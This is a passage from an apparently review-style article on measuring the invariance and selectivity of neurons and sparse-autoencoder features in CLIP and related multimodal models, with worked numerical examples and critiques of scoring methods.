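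They tested selectivity by ranking 3,999 face photographs from the AffectNet collection by their similarity to each direction. Precision is the share of the top 50 that had the right label. About 12.5% would be right by chance, because the eight classes are similar in size. In a separate test, they assigned each photograph from the six emotion classes to the direction with the highest score. Recall is the share of an emotion's photographs assigned to that emotion's direction. The ranges cover the three models.

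| Emotion | Precision in top 50 | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 84–92% | 89–93% |
| Sadness | 82–90% | 47–54% |
| Fear | 70–72% | 45–52% |
| Disgust | 66–80% | 30–37% |
| Surprise | 54–58% | 31–36% |
| Anger | 38–60% | 29–52% |

Happiness does well on both precision and recall. The top of a ranking can be misleading, though. For disgust, 80% of the top 50 photographs in one model were correct, but recall was only 34%. Each class has about 500 photographs, so even a perfect top 50 would cover only about a tenth of them. Precision and recall were also measured by different procedures, so no single threshold gives both figures.

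This tests selectivity, but only against faces with other expressions, so the happiness direction might also respond to birthday cakes or sunny beaches. The results are also about directions in models that combine pictures and text in the same layers, so they don't show that any single neuron in CLIP is cross-modally invariant or selective for a single concept.

### Emotion neurons for speech and faces

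In *Emotion Across Speech and Faces*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied individual neurons in three models that accept sound as well as pictures. They measured how often each neuron fired for anger, fear, happiness, sadness and neutral expression, first in recorded speech and then in photographs of faces. Each neuron's score was its firing rate for the emotion it fired for most often minus its rate for the second most frequent. For each emotion, they selected the highest-scoring 0.5% of neurons in the part of the model that generates text.

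The neuron sets for speech and faces overlapped only slightly, but the overlap was usually larger when the emotions matched. If both sets were random, they would share about 0.25% of their combined members. Comparing matching with mismatched emotions is a better test because it accounts for neurons that fire often in both tasks. The overlap for mismatched emotions was often close to zero.

The researchers then switched off neurons chosen from speech while the models judged faces. In Gemma-4-12B, accuracy on the matching emotion fell from 60.5% to 42.4%, while average accuracy on the other emotions hardly changed. Switching off random neurons had little effect. The reverse test, with neurons chosen from faces, reduced accuracy on speech from 35.9% to 27.3%. The effects were smaller in the other two models.

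These results are evidence that sets of neurons, though not necessarily each neuron in them, are invariant across modalities. They are weaker evidence of selectivity, because the score compares only five categories and depends on the gap between firing rates, regardless of how high those rates are. Suppose one neuron fires 60% of the time for anger, 55% for fear and 50% for each of the other three categories, while another fires 4% of the time for anger and never for anything else. The first scores higher, 5 points to 4, even though only about 23% of its firings are for anger, compared with all of the second neuron's.

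The accuracy figures have a similar weakness. Accuracy on angry faces measures recall, so it would also fall if the intervention made the model less likely to answer "anger" in general. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some late-layer neurons may be involved in choosing an answer. They shuffled the options and asked for a letter, which makes it less likely that these neurons are tied to particular answer words. They also report noticeable effects on emotions other than the intended one, so the sharing between speech and faces is not perfectly specific.

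### Naming the concept first

One way to settle how broad a concept should be is to choose it before looking at any activations. If a researcher writes down "surprise" in advance, a strong response to frightened faces counts as an error, and nobody can make it a success by relabelling the neuron "alarm". Network Dissection, an early method, works roughly like this. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), a review and test of such methods, groups it with methods that choose descriptions from concepts labelled in advance.

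This prevents convenient relabelling, but a neuron could still fail because the label was badly chosen. For example, CLIP's Europe neuron responds to the names of European cities, but its United States neuron generally doesn't respond to the names of American ones. Narrower neurons, such as a West Coast neuron, respond to those instead. Someone who chose "the United States and everything in it" in advance would conclude that the United States neuron misses most of its concept. The breadth of these neurons also varies between models. Goh and colleagues found that some versions of CLIP have a neuron for the UK, while in others the UK seems to be part of a Europe neuron.

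The same word can mean different things in different collections. Xing and colleagues repeated their ranking with directions and photographs from a second collection of faces, RAF-DB. For disgust, only 6% to 16% of the top 50 photographs now had the right label, and most of the rest showed happy or neutral faces. But the disgust directions still identified about half or more of the disgusted faces in the forced choice among six emotions. Choosing the word "disgust" in advance would not have been enough to predict which of these results to expect.

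### Checking near neighbours

Researchers can also test a neuron on the concepts most likely to be confused with its own. For a surprise neuron, the obvious choice is fear, since both emotions can involve wide eyes and an open mouth. If the neuron responds equally to both, "alarm" would be a better label than "surprise".

On AffectNet, Xing and colleagues found that 70% to 72% of the top 50 images for the fear direction were labelled fear and 18% to 22% were labelled surprise. The direction therefore distinguishes fear from surprise, but surprise accounts for most of its errors. Anger was likewise the most common error for disgust. People make similar mistakes with faces, so some of these errors may come from photographs that show both emotions or are mislabelled. Repeating the test using only photographs that several people label the same way would show how much of the confusion remains.

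The neighbouring emotions to test against aren't always obvious. With the RAF-DB collection, anger made up 20% to 24% of the fear direction's top 50 images, so a test against surprise alone would have missed much of the confusion. The grouping of emotions can also change between layers of a model. Zhang and colleagues found that some attention heads in the middle layers were used for sadness, anger and fear but not happiness, while heads in deeper layers were used for nearly all the emotions. A unit might therefore fail to separate fear from anger because its concept is negative emotion in general.

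Testing a neuron on near neighbours of a concept helps to decide between a narrow concept and a slightly broader one. It can't reveal a distant second meaning, because nobody testing for waste containers would choose necklaces as a near neighbour.

### Predicting new responses

A third approach is to test whether one description predicts how the neuron will respond to images that weren't used to write it. *NeuronScope* (2026) applies this idea to neurons in language models. It sorts the passages that strongly activate a neuron into groups, describes each group, and scores each description by how well it predicts activations on new text. If one description predicts new responses about as well as several do, there is little reason to say that the neuron has several concepts.

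For the "mental illness" neuron, this method would have to include moderate activations, or it would miss the sad faces. *Beyond Top Activations* mentions a method that divides a neuron's activations into five ranges and describes each range separately. That method might well produce "sadness" for one range and "mental illness" for another, but we would still have to decide whether the two count as one concept.

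Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a single concept, either. The description "waste containers or necklaces" might predict the waste-container neuron's responses very well. A stricter test would be to write the description from one group of responses and use it to predict another. Someone who knew only that a neuron responds to "therapy", "depression" and "psycho" could probably guess that it also responds to unhappy faces, but nobody who saw only waste containers would guess necklaces.

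A description does well on this test if it extends to new cases, which a list of unrelated items can't do. But several descriptions may extend equally well, such as "mental illness" and "what people write about when they are unwell". Oikarinen and colleagues doubt that many neurons have a single correct description, partly because some respond to visual patterns that have no name. The result also depends on who does the guessing, since a psychiatrist might connect responses that look unrelated to someone else. Xu and colleagues met the same difficulty with a neuron for airplanes and airports. A successful prediction would show that "aviation" is a useful label for that neuron, but "airplane" and "airport" could still be two concepts.

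## What evidence would show that a neuron responds to nothing else

After choosing a concept for a neuron, such as aviation or mental illness, we still have to show that nothing else makes the neuron fire. Researchers usually start with the images that activate the neuron most strongly, or generate an image that does. Both methods are good at revealing a neuron's main subject but poor at revealing a second one.

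### Why the strongest responses look pure

Suppose a neuron responds to both umbrellas and banjos, but somewhat more strongly to umbrellas, and the two are equally common. The chance that an image's activation exceeds t standard deviations is e^(−t/3) for umbrellas and e^(−t/2) for banjos. These rates are invented, but CLIP's activations do have roughly exponential tails. Above 5 standard deviations, banjos cause about 30% of the neuron's firings. Above 30, they cause less than 1%, so 50 images from that range would probably include no banjos.

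Whether a neuron appears selective also depends on how many images are examined. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the images that most strongly activated each neuron and asked whether a single visual feature explained them all. As they increased the number of images from 2 to 50, GPT-5.4 classified fewer neurons as monosemantic.

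The same study compares two neurons in the same layer of Pythia-6.9B, a text-only language model. The strongest examples for both had been labelled as JavaScript. Dravid and colleagues ranked functions from a collection of code in six languages by how strongly they activated each neuron, then took the highest-ranked functions until they had as much code as the collection's JavaScript portion, about 6% of the total. They compared each selection with the real JavaScript using F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. One neuron scored 0.98. The other scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 for a random selection, and seemed to respond to web programming more broadly, including PHP. This is only one pair of neurons, but their shared label was not enough to predict the difference.

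Generated images have a similar weakness. For a neuron with several facets, they may mix the facets together, as mentioned earlier, or show only one. Goh and colleagues therefore developed a version that steers the image towards a theme, such as faces or text. They first train a simple classifier, with weights w, to distinguish pictures of the theme from ordinary pictures using the activations g(x) of an early layer. They then look for the image x that maximises

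f(g(x)) + wᵀ(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)))

where f gives the neuron's activation and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The gradient ∇f measures how much each early activation affects the neuron, so the second term rewards features that belong to the theme and also drive the neuron.

This produces much clearer images, but the researcher has to choose the themes. If nobody thinks to try jewellery, the images generated for the waste-container neuron may never include a necklace, even if necklaces activate it. Each generated image is an example of something that activates the neuron, so trying more themes can't establish that nothing else does.

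### Labelling images from every range of activation

Goh and colleagues' labelled-image plots, which they used for the Trump and "mental illness" neurons, include the weaker responses. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on a large set of images and divide the span between the lowest and highest activations into ranges of equal width.
2. Sample the same number of images from each range.
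3. Give the images to a labeller who cannot see the activations and who sorts them into categories.
4. Plot the share of each category within each range.

The plot for the East Africa neuron, based on more than 400 images, shows that the strongest activations come from flags and country names, while moderate activations, which are much more common, correspond to ethnicity. Goh and colleagues write that this was the first neuron they had studied closely with such a distinct change between medium and strong activations. Anyone who looked only at the strongest images would have described it as a detector of national symbols and missed what it usually responds to.

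The plot doesn't make clear what to call the neuron. The word that activates it most strongly is "Ghana", which is in West Africa, so even "East Africa" is a doubtful label. A labeller would also count a correct response as unrelated if they didn't recognise the word involved. An image generated for a South African neuron contained the word "Imbewu", and the researchers had to look it up to learn that it was the title of a South African television drama.

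Goh and colleagues also warn that these plots show a neuron's precision but not its recall. Even the precision is easy to misread, because each range contributes the same number of images to the plot but not to the neuron's activity. Here is an invented neuron, tested on ten million images, with 50 labelled images from each range:

| Activation (standard deviations) | Images in this range | Labelled images that show the concept |
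|---|---|---|
| 5–10 | 100,000 | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| 10–15 | 20,000 | 15 of 50 (30%) |
| 15–20 | 4,000 | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| 20–25 | 800 | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| 25–30 | 160 | 48 of 50 (96%) |

Across the labelled images, 148 of 250 show the concept, or 59%. But the precision over all the firings above 5 standard deviations is

Σ nₖpₖ / Σ nₖ

where nₖ is the number of images in range k and pₖ is the share of them that show the concept. This comes to about 16%, because four-fifths of the firings are in the lowest range. The repair is simple. Researchers who sample from the ranges already have to record every image's activation, so they could publish the number of images in each range alongside the plot.

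Recall is harder to estimate. Suppose 200,000 of the ten million images show the concept. Only about 20,000 of them activate the neuron above 5 standard deviations, so its recall is about 10%. The other 180,000 make up less than 2% of the nearly 9.9 million images with lower activations. If most of those lower-activation images fall into a single range around zero, a sample of 50 from that range would contain about one missed image, and the plot would look almost the same as if the neuron had missed none.

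To measure recall, researchers have to start with images of the concept and record how the neuron responds, as Goh and colleagues did with photographs of Trump and other people at microphones. They acknowledge that the images may not be representative. An image search for a politician mostly returns clear, well-lit photographs, which could make recall look higher than it is.

### Inputs that nobody has tested

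Even a correctly weighted plot only covers the images in the dataset. If a neuron doesn't fire on any of n randomly chosen images that don't show its concept, we can be 95% confident that it fires on fewer than about 3/n of all such images. The Jennifer Aniston cell did not respond to 80 pictures of other things. Even if those pictures had been a random sample, the cell could still have responded to almost 4% of everything else. The umbrella neuron in the earlier example would reach 90% selectivity only if it fired on at most 1 in 9,500 other images. To be 95% confident of that, we would need to test it on about 28,500 randomly chosen images without umbrellas and find that it fired on none of them.

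Random samples are also likely to miss rare concepts. If 1 in 10,000 images shows a necklace, a random sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none. The 3/n limit applies only to images from the same source as the sample. A neuron that responds only to its concept in holiday photographs may still respond to unrelated diagrams or book covers.

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues have tried to reduce this problem by testing units on as many inputs as possible. Gale and colleagues summarise the group's early studies, which used recurrent networks (networks that process a sequence one item at a time) to recall lists of words. The researchers plotted a unit's response to each word as a separate point. Some units responded more strongly to every word containing a particular letter, such as "j", than to any word without it. These perfectly selective units appeared only when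 the networks had to remember several words at once. Bowers's group suggested that the units keep the words from blending together in memory.

Researchers can test a unit on every word in a small vocabulary, but they can't test it on every possible image, so they use a very large set instead. Gale and colleagues tested about 5,200 of AlexNet's units on ImageNet photographs. They applied the same strict standard, which requires every image of a class to activate the unit more than any image outside the class does. They also used a more forgiving version, which measures the share of images in the class that activate the unit more than every image outside it. They found no units "even remotely" as selective as those in the recurrent networks. The units that scored best on other measures failed to respond to most of their preferred class, responded to many other images, or did both. The results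 were similar for some supposed object detectors in two later networks, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet.

The same study explains why earlier researchers had reached more favourable conclusions. Some had called a unit an object detector if more than 75% of its 60 strongest images shared a label, which ignores nearly all of its activity. Others had compared average activations, using

(μ_A − μ_other) / (μ_A + μ_other)

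where μ_A is the average for the preferred class and μ_other is the average for everything else. Suppose a unit averages 10 for lighthouses and 1 for other images. It scores 0.82, which seems high. But the average of 1 could come from an activation of 10 for a tenth of all other images and zero for the rest. If 1 in 1,000 images shows a lighthouse, only about 1% of the unit's strong firings would then be on lighthouses.

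The AlexNet study still leaves many inputs untested, because it used photographs from 1,000 labelled classes. Gale and colleagues also left out the images that AlexNet had misclassified, almost half of the original 1.3 million. Those images are probably the most likely to activate the wrong units, so including them might have made the units look even less selective.

### Scoring a neuron by how similar its images are

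Labelling images by hand is slow, so several researchers have tried to automate it. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduces the MonoSemanticity score, which is the average similarity between pairs of images, weighted by how strongly both images activate the neuron. The researchers first rescale the neuron's activations so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. If aₙ is the rescaled activation for image n, and sₙₘ is the cosine similarity between the vectors that a separate image encoder gives images n and m, then

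MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

where both sums run over all pairs of different images. (The printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. But the researchers describe the score as a weighted average and report values of 1.00, which the printed version could reach only if every image activated the neuron fully.)

The score uses every image, so it avoids an arbitrary cut-off for the strongest ones. But it measures whether a neuron's images are similar to each other, and images of a single concept can be very different. Suppose that one neuron responds equally to two photographs of a person and two images of the person's written name, and has a rescaled activation of zero for everything else. The similarity is 0.8 within each form and 0.2 across forms. Two of the six pairs are within a form and four are across forms, so the score is

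(2 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.2) / 6 = 0.4

Another neuron responds equally to the faces of four different people, whose photographs all have a similarity of 0.6 to each other. It scores 0.6. The first neuron responds to one person in two forms, while the second responds to four people in one form, and yet the second looks more monosemantic. (If it responded to all faces, we could call it a face neuron and the higher score would be fair. But it would get the same score if it responded to only these four.)

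A score like this can penalise invariance, because it falls with each additional form a neuron recognises. With many images in each of k forms and the same similarities as before, the score approaches 0.2 + 0.6/k, which is 0.5 for two forms, 0.4 for three and 0.35 for four.

The size of the penalty depends on the encoder used to measure similarity. The main results use DINOv2, which was trained on images without captions and so is unlikely to place a photograph of someone near an image of their name. The appendix repeats the measurements with a version of CLIP, which can read text in images and would probably give a smaller penalty. But CLIP might overstate the similarity between unrelated words, because it gives similar vectors to any two images of black text on white. In another CLIP model, Goh and colleagues measured a raw cosine similarity of about 0.98 between images of the words "Terrorism"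 and "Muslim". If the version in the appendix behaves similarly, a neuron that responds to many unrelated words could get a very high score.

These are predictions from the formula, not measured results, because the researchers used ImageNet photographs and did not compare photographs with written names. They also checked the score against human judgement by showing people the 16 images that most strongly activated each of two neurons and asking which set "looks more similar and focused on the same thing". The majority agreed with the score for 79% of the pairs, but for only about 56% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1. This check doesn't remove the concern, because asking which images look more similar favours neurons that respond to a single form, as the score does.

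The score is also of little use for judging CLIP's original neurons. In every layer the researchers tested, these neurons averaged 0.0135 with DINOv2, with a standard deviation of at most 0.0004. This is probably because most images fall near the middle of the rescaled range and so still have considerable weight. Suppose that a neuron's activation is 1 for 50 koala photographs and 0.5 for 49,950 other images. The koalas make up only 1,225 of about 1.25 billion pairs, so the score is almost the average similarity of all pairs, and it would be about the same if the neuron's 50 strongest images had nothing in common. Selectivity scores also barely varied in a student thesis on CLIP neurons that is hosted by Harvard and not peer-reviewed.

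A low score is therefore weak evidence that a CLIP neuron is polysemantic, because it may only mean that the neuron's activation is rarely near its minimum. This matters when researchers use the score to compare CLIP's neurons with learned features, most of which are zero for most images.

### Clusters and model judges

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, looked for several concepts directly. They took the 50 image patches that most strongly activated each neuron in the later layers of ResNet-50, an image classifier, and converted them into vectors with CLIP. They sorted the vectors into two to five clusters and computed three scores:

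- **S** is high if the clusters are compact and far apart.
- **Q** is high if the clusters match the labels of the images that the patches came from.
- **D** is high if each cluster's average vector matches one text description clearly better than the next best.

The Polysemanticity Index is the product of three scores. Each score is first compared with values from randomised data and converted to a number between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means no better than chance, so a neuron at chance level on all three gets 0.125. For the last group of layers, the index ranked a real neuron above a randomised one about 99% of the time.

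However, the randomisation for S is questionable. Gupta and Kumar rotate the vectors at random, but rotation doesn't change the distances between them, so any clusters should remain. Comparing the original data with data that has the same clusters can't show that those clusters are unusual.

An invariant neuron could also do badly on this index. If a neuron responds to photographs of a dog breed and to its written name, the patches might form two compact clusters with clear descriptions, so S and D would be close to 1. If all the images had the same label, Q would stay at chance level, 0.5. The index would then be about 0.5, four times the value for a neuron at chance on all three scores, even though the neuron responds to only one concept. The label score therefore only partly prevents invariant neurons from doing badly.

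To test whether a neuron's activation depends on the clusters, Gupta and Kumar replaced the most active patch in an image with another patch. For ten neurons with high scores, a patch from the same cluster increased the activation, while a patch from a different cluster reduced it. They interpret this as evidence that the clusters are real features. But this is puzzling for a polysemantic neuron, because patches from the other cluster were also among the 50 that activated it most and should activate it here too. Perhaps those patches fit poorly into the surrounding image.

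The index can miss a second concept that appears only at moderate activations. The rankings also depend on arbitrary choices, such as the number of patches. The correlation between the rankings from 40 and 50 patches was only about 0.42.

Dravid and colleagues' model judge is more flexible because it can use general knowledge. Its instructions allow an abstract concept to count as a single feature, so it could in principle group a face and a name together. In the main experiment, Dravid and colleagues gave the judge the 20 images that activated each neuron most strongly, with maps of where the neuron was active. They used OpenCLIP, an open family of CLIP models, and images generated from ImageNet labels.

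To see how neurons change as models grow, one study compared each OpenCLIP model with an image generator of similar size. It looked for pairs of neurons, one in each model, whose activations on the same images were each other's closest match. The number of these shared neurons grew as a power of the total number of neurons, with exponents between about 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has only about four times as many shared ones.

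In larger models, the judge classified a higher fraction of the shared neurons as monosemantic, but a lower fraction of the others. Dravid and colleagues attribute this to the competition for capacity described earlier, and add that different models are most likely to share the features that have monosemantic neurons. If this is right, neurons that recur across CLIP models, such as the Trump neuron, may be more selective than typical neurons.

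Dravid and colleagues tested the judge by showing it ten new images for each neuron and asking it to choose the ones that would activate the neuron. Five of the images activated the neuron almost as strongly as the first 20, and five came from the lower half of its activations. The judge's precision was 87% and its recall 70%, which implies that it wrongly chose about 11% of the low-activation images. At that error rate, fewer than 1% of its choices would be correct in a natural sample where only 1 in 1,000 images activated the neuron. The test also left out moderate activations, where the East Africa neuron's behaviour changes.

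### When two concepts share a word

All these methods can show that a neuron responds to two concepts without showing why. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, studied one possible reason in nine text-only language models. A neuron that fires for both a bank that lends money and a river bank might encode both meanings, or it might respond to the word "bank" at a stage before the model's processing distinguishes them.

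Ait Hou and Hwa separated these possibilities by comparing pairs of sentences:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" (lender) and "bank" (lender) | "bank" (lender) and "bank" (river) |
| **Different word** | "bank" (lender) and "lender" | "bank" (lender) and an unrelated word |

For 407 words with more than one meaning, they measured how similar the neurons' activations were in each pair. In all nine models, sharing a word produced more overlap than sharing a meaning. In LLaMA-2-70B, the largest, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for different words with the same meaning. They express the difference as a ratio:

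R = (same word only − same meaning only) / (both the same − neither the same)

A positive R means the word contributes more than the meaning. In GPT-2, R fell from about 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so later layers depended less on the word itself but still depended on it.

Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that much of what researchers measure as polysemanticity isn't evidence of superposition. But this doesn't show that the neurons are selective for a concept. A neuron that fires for every use of "bank" is selective for a word, but half of its firings might have nothing to do with money.

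CLIP's image encoder may have the same problem, since it reads words in pictures. The conjoined neuron for Philadelphia and the Philippines could be an example. Researchers could run a similar test on a neuron that seems to represent seals, using photographs of the animal, photographs of wax seals, and images of the words "seal" and "sea lion". A neuron for the animal should respond to its photographs and to "sea lion", but not to wax seals. A neuron for the written word should respond to "seal" but to neither kind of photograph.

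### A design that measures both properties

Measuring invariance and selectivity together requires varying both the concept and the form in which it appears, as the seal test does. In a full version, researchers would choose the concepts before looking at the activations and show each one in photographs, drawings, symbols and writing. Images of one concept could then serve as distractors for neurons that seem to represent another.

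Each neuron would also need its own distractors. For the waste-container neuron, near distractors might include recycling symbols, flowerpots and the word "waist", which resemble its concept in meaning, appearance or spelling. Far distractors, such as necklaces, should come from a large random sample of images, ideally from the same source as the training data. This sample would also show how common each concept is in each form.

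Researchers could then divide the random sample into ranges of activation, have people who don't know the hypothesis label images from every range, and weight the results by the number of images in each range. They would report precision and recall for each form at the same set of thresholds. They would calculate precision with Bayes' theorem, as before, but use each form's own base rate and rate of stray firing.

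A hypothetical neuron that responds to umbrellas shows why separate results for each type of image matter. The test uses ten million images, of which 90% are photographs, 5% are drawings and 5% are images of text.

| Form | Images that show the concept | Recall | Stray firings | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 9,000 | 90% | 899 | 90% |
| Drawings | 500 | 80% | 100 | 80% |
| Written words | 50 | 60% | 500 | 6% |
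| All forms together | 9,550 | 89% | 1,499 | 85% |

When the neuron fires for a written word, that word is something other than "umbrella" 94% of the time, even though the combined figures suggest the neuron is fairly selective for umbrellas.

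## Whether learned features have both properties

If concepts correspond to directions, a layer of mixed neurons could still contain a separate direction for each concept. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to find such directions. If an SAE found a direction whose activation rose for umbrellas in photographs, drawings and writing, and for nothing else, CLIP would have a representation of umbrellas that was both invariant and selective, even if no single neuron was. The last point of dispute is whether SAEs find directions like this.

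### How researchers train a sparse autoencoder

An SAE takes a vector v of activations from CLIP, converts it into a list z of feature activations, and rebuilds the vector from that list:

z = σ(E(v − b))

v̂ = Dz + b

E and D are matrices, b is a bias, and σ sets most entries of z to zero. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, so v̂ is a weighted sum of the active features' directions, plus b. The list is usually several times longer than v. CLIP itself stays fixed while training adjusts the SAE to minimise

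‖v − v̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second penalises the total amount of activation, which favours describing each image with few features. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Neither term refers to concepts, but researchers hope that the sparsest description of an image will be a list of the things in it.

Many newer SAEs limit the number of active features directly. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* used BatchTopK, which limits the average to 20 active features per image. In a batch of 4,096 images, it keeps the 81,920 largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so a busy image can use more than 20 features and a plain one fewer.

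Allowing fewer active features per image makes an SAE's features look cleaner but leaves out more of CLIP's activations. In one comparison, SAEs with 1, 20 and 50 active features per image accounted for 31%, 67% and 75% of the variance in those activations. Their average MonoSemanticity scores, which measure how similar a feature's images are, were 0.37, 0.16 and 0.07. The SAE with 20 active features therefore left a third of the variance unexplained, and a concept could be in that part.

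### SAE features compared with CLIP's neurons

The same study trained SAEs on class-token activations from ImageNet photographs, taken at five points in ViT-L/14-336, a large version of CLIP. The table shows results for Matryoshka SAEs, a nested design in which the first features are trained to reconstruct the activations on their own and later features add detail. "Same width" means the SAE has as many features as the layer has neurons.

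| Layer | CLIP's neurons, average | SAE average, same width | SAE average, 4 times as wide | SAE average, 64 times as wide | Best SAE feature, same width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.0135 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.84 |
| 17 | 0.0135 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.86 |
| 22 | 0.0135 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| 23 | 0.0135 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.82 |
| Last | 0.0135 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.82 |

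The best neuron in each CLIP layer scored only 0.01. In the last layer, about 90% of the features in a sparse autoencoder with the same number of units scored higher than the original neurons, so the improvement doesn't depend on having more units.

The comparison disadvantages CLIP's neurons more than it appears to. Their scores are low partly because the neurons are rarely near their minimum activation, as explained earlier. The "neurons" here are also coordinates of the class token. Unlike the neurons in the 2021 work, they don't each pass through a rectifier, so we have less reason to expect them to have individual meanings.

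The best scores are also a poor guide to the other features. In the SAEs with 64 times as many features as neurons, the best feature scored 1.00 in every layer. The last layer's SAE has 49,152 features, and about 22 are active for each image. On ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the average feature would fire only about 23 times, and some would fire just two or three times. A feature that fired only for two nearly identical photographs could get a perfect score without representing a general concept.

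The score is also higher for narrower concepts. When the researchers trained a nested SAE on photographs of plants and animals, the average score rose from 0.06 in the first group of features to 0.24 in the last, whose images tended to come from narrower biological categories. A feature for all birds could therefore score lower than one for owls even if both were equally selective.

The advantage is much smaller on a different measure. In *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025) calculated how much more similar the inputs that most strongly activated each feature were to each other than random inputs were. For images, SAE features scored 0.120, against 0.113 for the coordinates of CLIP's own output. For captions, they scored lower, at 0.244 against 0.451. The two studies used different CLIP models and SAEs, so their results don't contradict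 each other, but the size of the improvement clearly depends on how researchers measure it.

There is better evidence that SAE features affect behaviour. The 2025 study inserted an SAE into the image encoder of LLaVA, gave the model a blank white image and asked for a short love poem. As the researchers raised the activation of a "pencil" feature, the poem turned into one about pencils. This shows how the feature affects the output, but not which inputs activate it. The study used ordinary photographs throughout, so it didn't test whether the features respond to drawings or written names.

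### Features for one modality only

CLIP's final vectors for images and captions lie in the same space, so one SAE can learn from both. Even so, a photograph of a dog and the caption "a dog" often don't activate the same feature. Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026) call this a "split dictionary" in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*. The dictionary is the SAE's full set of directions, and in a completely split one, no image shares an active feature with any caption.

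In practice, SAE features are only partly split by modality. Kaushik and colleagues trained an SAE with 8,192 features on photographs and captions from the MS COCO collection and tested it on 10,000 new pairs. Of these features, 2,118 fired only for images, 652 only for captions, 5,364 for both and 58 for neither. The test for "both" is lenient, because a feature qualifies if it fires for just one image and one caption, even if the two are about different things.

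The effect is clearer when the model has to match images with text. CLIP can classify a photograph by comparing its vector with the vectors for the names of the possible classes. ViT-B/16, another version of CLIP, gets 68.6% of ImageNet images right this way. When Kaushik and colleagues compared the lists of SAE features instead, accuracy fell to 30.3%. Some of this loss would occur even without any split, because a list with only 32 active features leaves out information.

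A split dictionary also makes features hard to name. Researchers often label a feature with the word whose caption vector is closest to the feature's direction, which is unreliable if the feature never fires for captions. Kaushik and colleagues used such labels to identify the features a classifier relied on to recognise blonde hair. For the standard SAE, the top labels included "cactus", "polar bear" and "heron".

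They also prove that a split dictionary can always be replaced by one with better alignment between modalities. Suppose that the vectors x and y for a matching image and caption have a dot product greater than some c > 0. Each is a sum of features with non-negative weights, so

x · y = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ) > c

where the wᵢ are image features with weights aᵢ, and the wⱼ are caption features with weights bⱼ. If every image feature were perpendicular to every caption feature, the sum would be zero, so at least one pair must overlap.

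The proof then rewrites the caption feature in such a pair as a multiple of the image feature plus a remainder. For example, the caption feature (0.6, 0.8) equals 0.6 times the image feature (1, 0) plus 0.8 × (0, 1). If we add (0, 1) to the dictionary, the caption can use the image feature too, and the two lists overlap. Each caption needs at most one more active feature than before.

The theorem guarantees only that the lists overlap, not that the shared feature stands for one concept. The shared feature could stand for grass in images and baseball in captions. The theorem also allows one new direction for every training pair, which could mean millions of extra directions for a large training set.

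### Rewarding shared features

Kaushik and colleagues' practical remedy is to train on matching pairs and add a penalty to the loss. If zᵢ and uᵢ are the activations of feature i for the image and its caption, the penalty is proportional to

Σᵢ √(zᵢ² + uᵢ²)

Suppose the image and caption each need one feature with an activation of 1. If they use different features, the sum is 1 + 1 = 2. If they share one, it is √2, or about 1.41, so sharing reduces the penalty. At each training step, the researchers also hide the same random fifth of the features from both members of a pair, which encourages the image and caption to use the same features. The table shows classification accuracy with each method. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes.

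| What is compared | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE features | 65.7% | 41.8% | 30.3% |
| With the sharing penalty | 80.8% | 52.6% | 35.4% |
| With the penalty and hidden features | 84.2% | 55.4% | 37.3% |
| CLIP's own vectors | 91.6% | 68.7% | 68.6% |

The full method recovered about 71% of the accuracy lost on CIFAR-10 but only 18% on ImageNet. With MS COCO, it also raised the number of features that fired for both modalities from 5,364 to 6,909.

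Kaushik and colleagues' multimodal version of the MonoSemanticity score comes close to measuring both properties at once. It averages the similarity between the images and the captions that activate a feature, and is zero if the feature fires for only one modality. The new SAEs scored better than the standard one. But the score doesn't depend on how often a feature fires in each modality. A feature that fired for thousands of photographs of dogs and a single caption about a dog could score well while missing nearly every other caption about dogs.

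### One concept in two directions

The sharing penalty works best if a concept has the same direction in images and captions. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does by training one SAE on images and another on captions. They then looked for pairs of features, one from each SAE, whose activations rose and fell together across matching images and captions.

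One pair of features seemed to represent baseball. Their correlation was 0.67, but their directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.58, an angle of about 55 degrees. The directions in a pair for policemen were 60 degrees apart. In all four models tested, even pairs with correlations of at least 0.8 usually had noticeably different directions.

In a simplified model with a single concept, Lee and colleagues show that when one feature represents two such directions, its best direction lies halfway between them and loses a fraction (1 − ρ)/2 of the concept's squared strength, where ρ is their cosine similarity. For baseball, the loss would be 21%. They also show that a strong enough sharing penalty can make the SAE stop representing the concept at all.

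One proposal is to keep separate sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for images and text and match their features afterwards, choosing the pairing that gives the highest total correlation. This approach was compared with a single shared SAE by using lists of features from a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/32, to find the right caption for each MS COCO image and the right image for each caption. All the methods had the same total number of SAE parameters.

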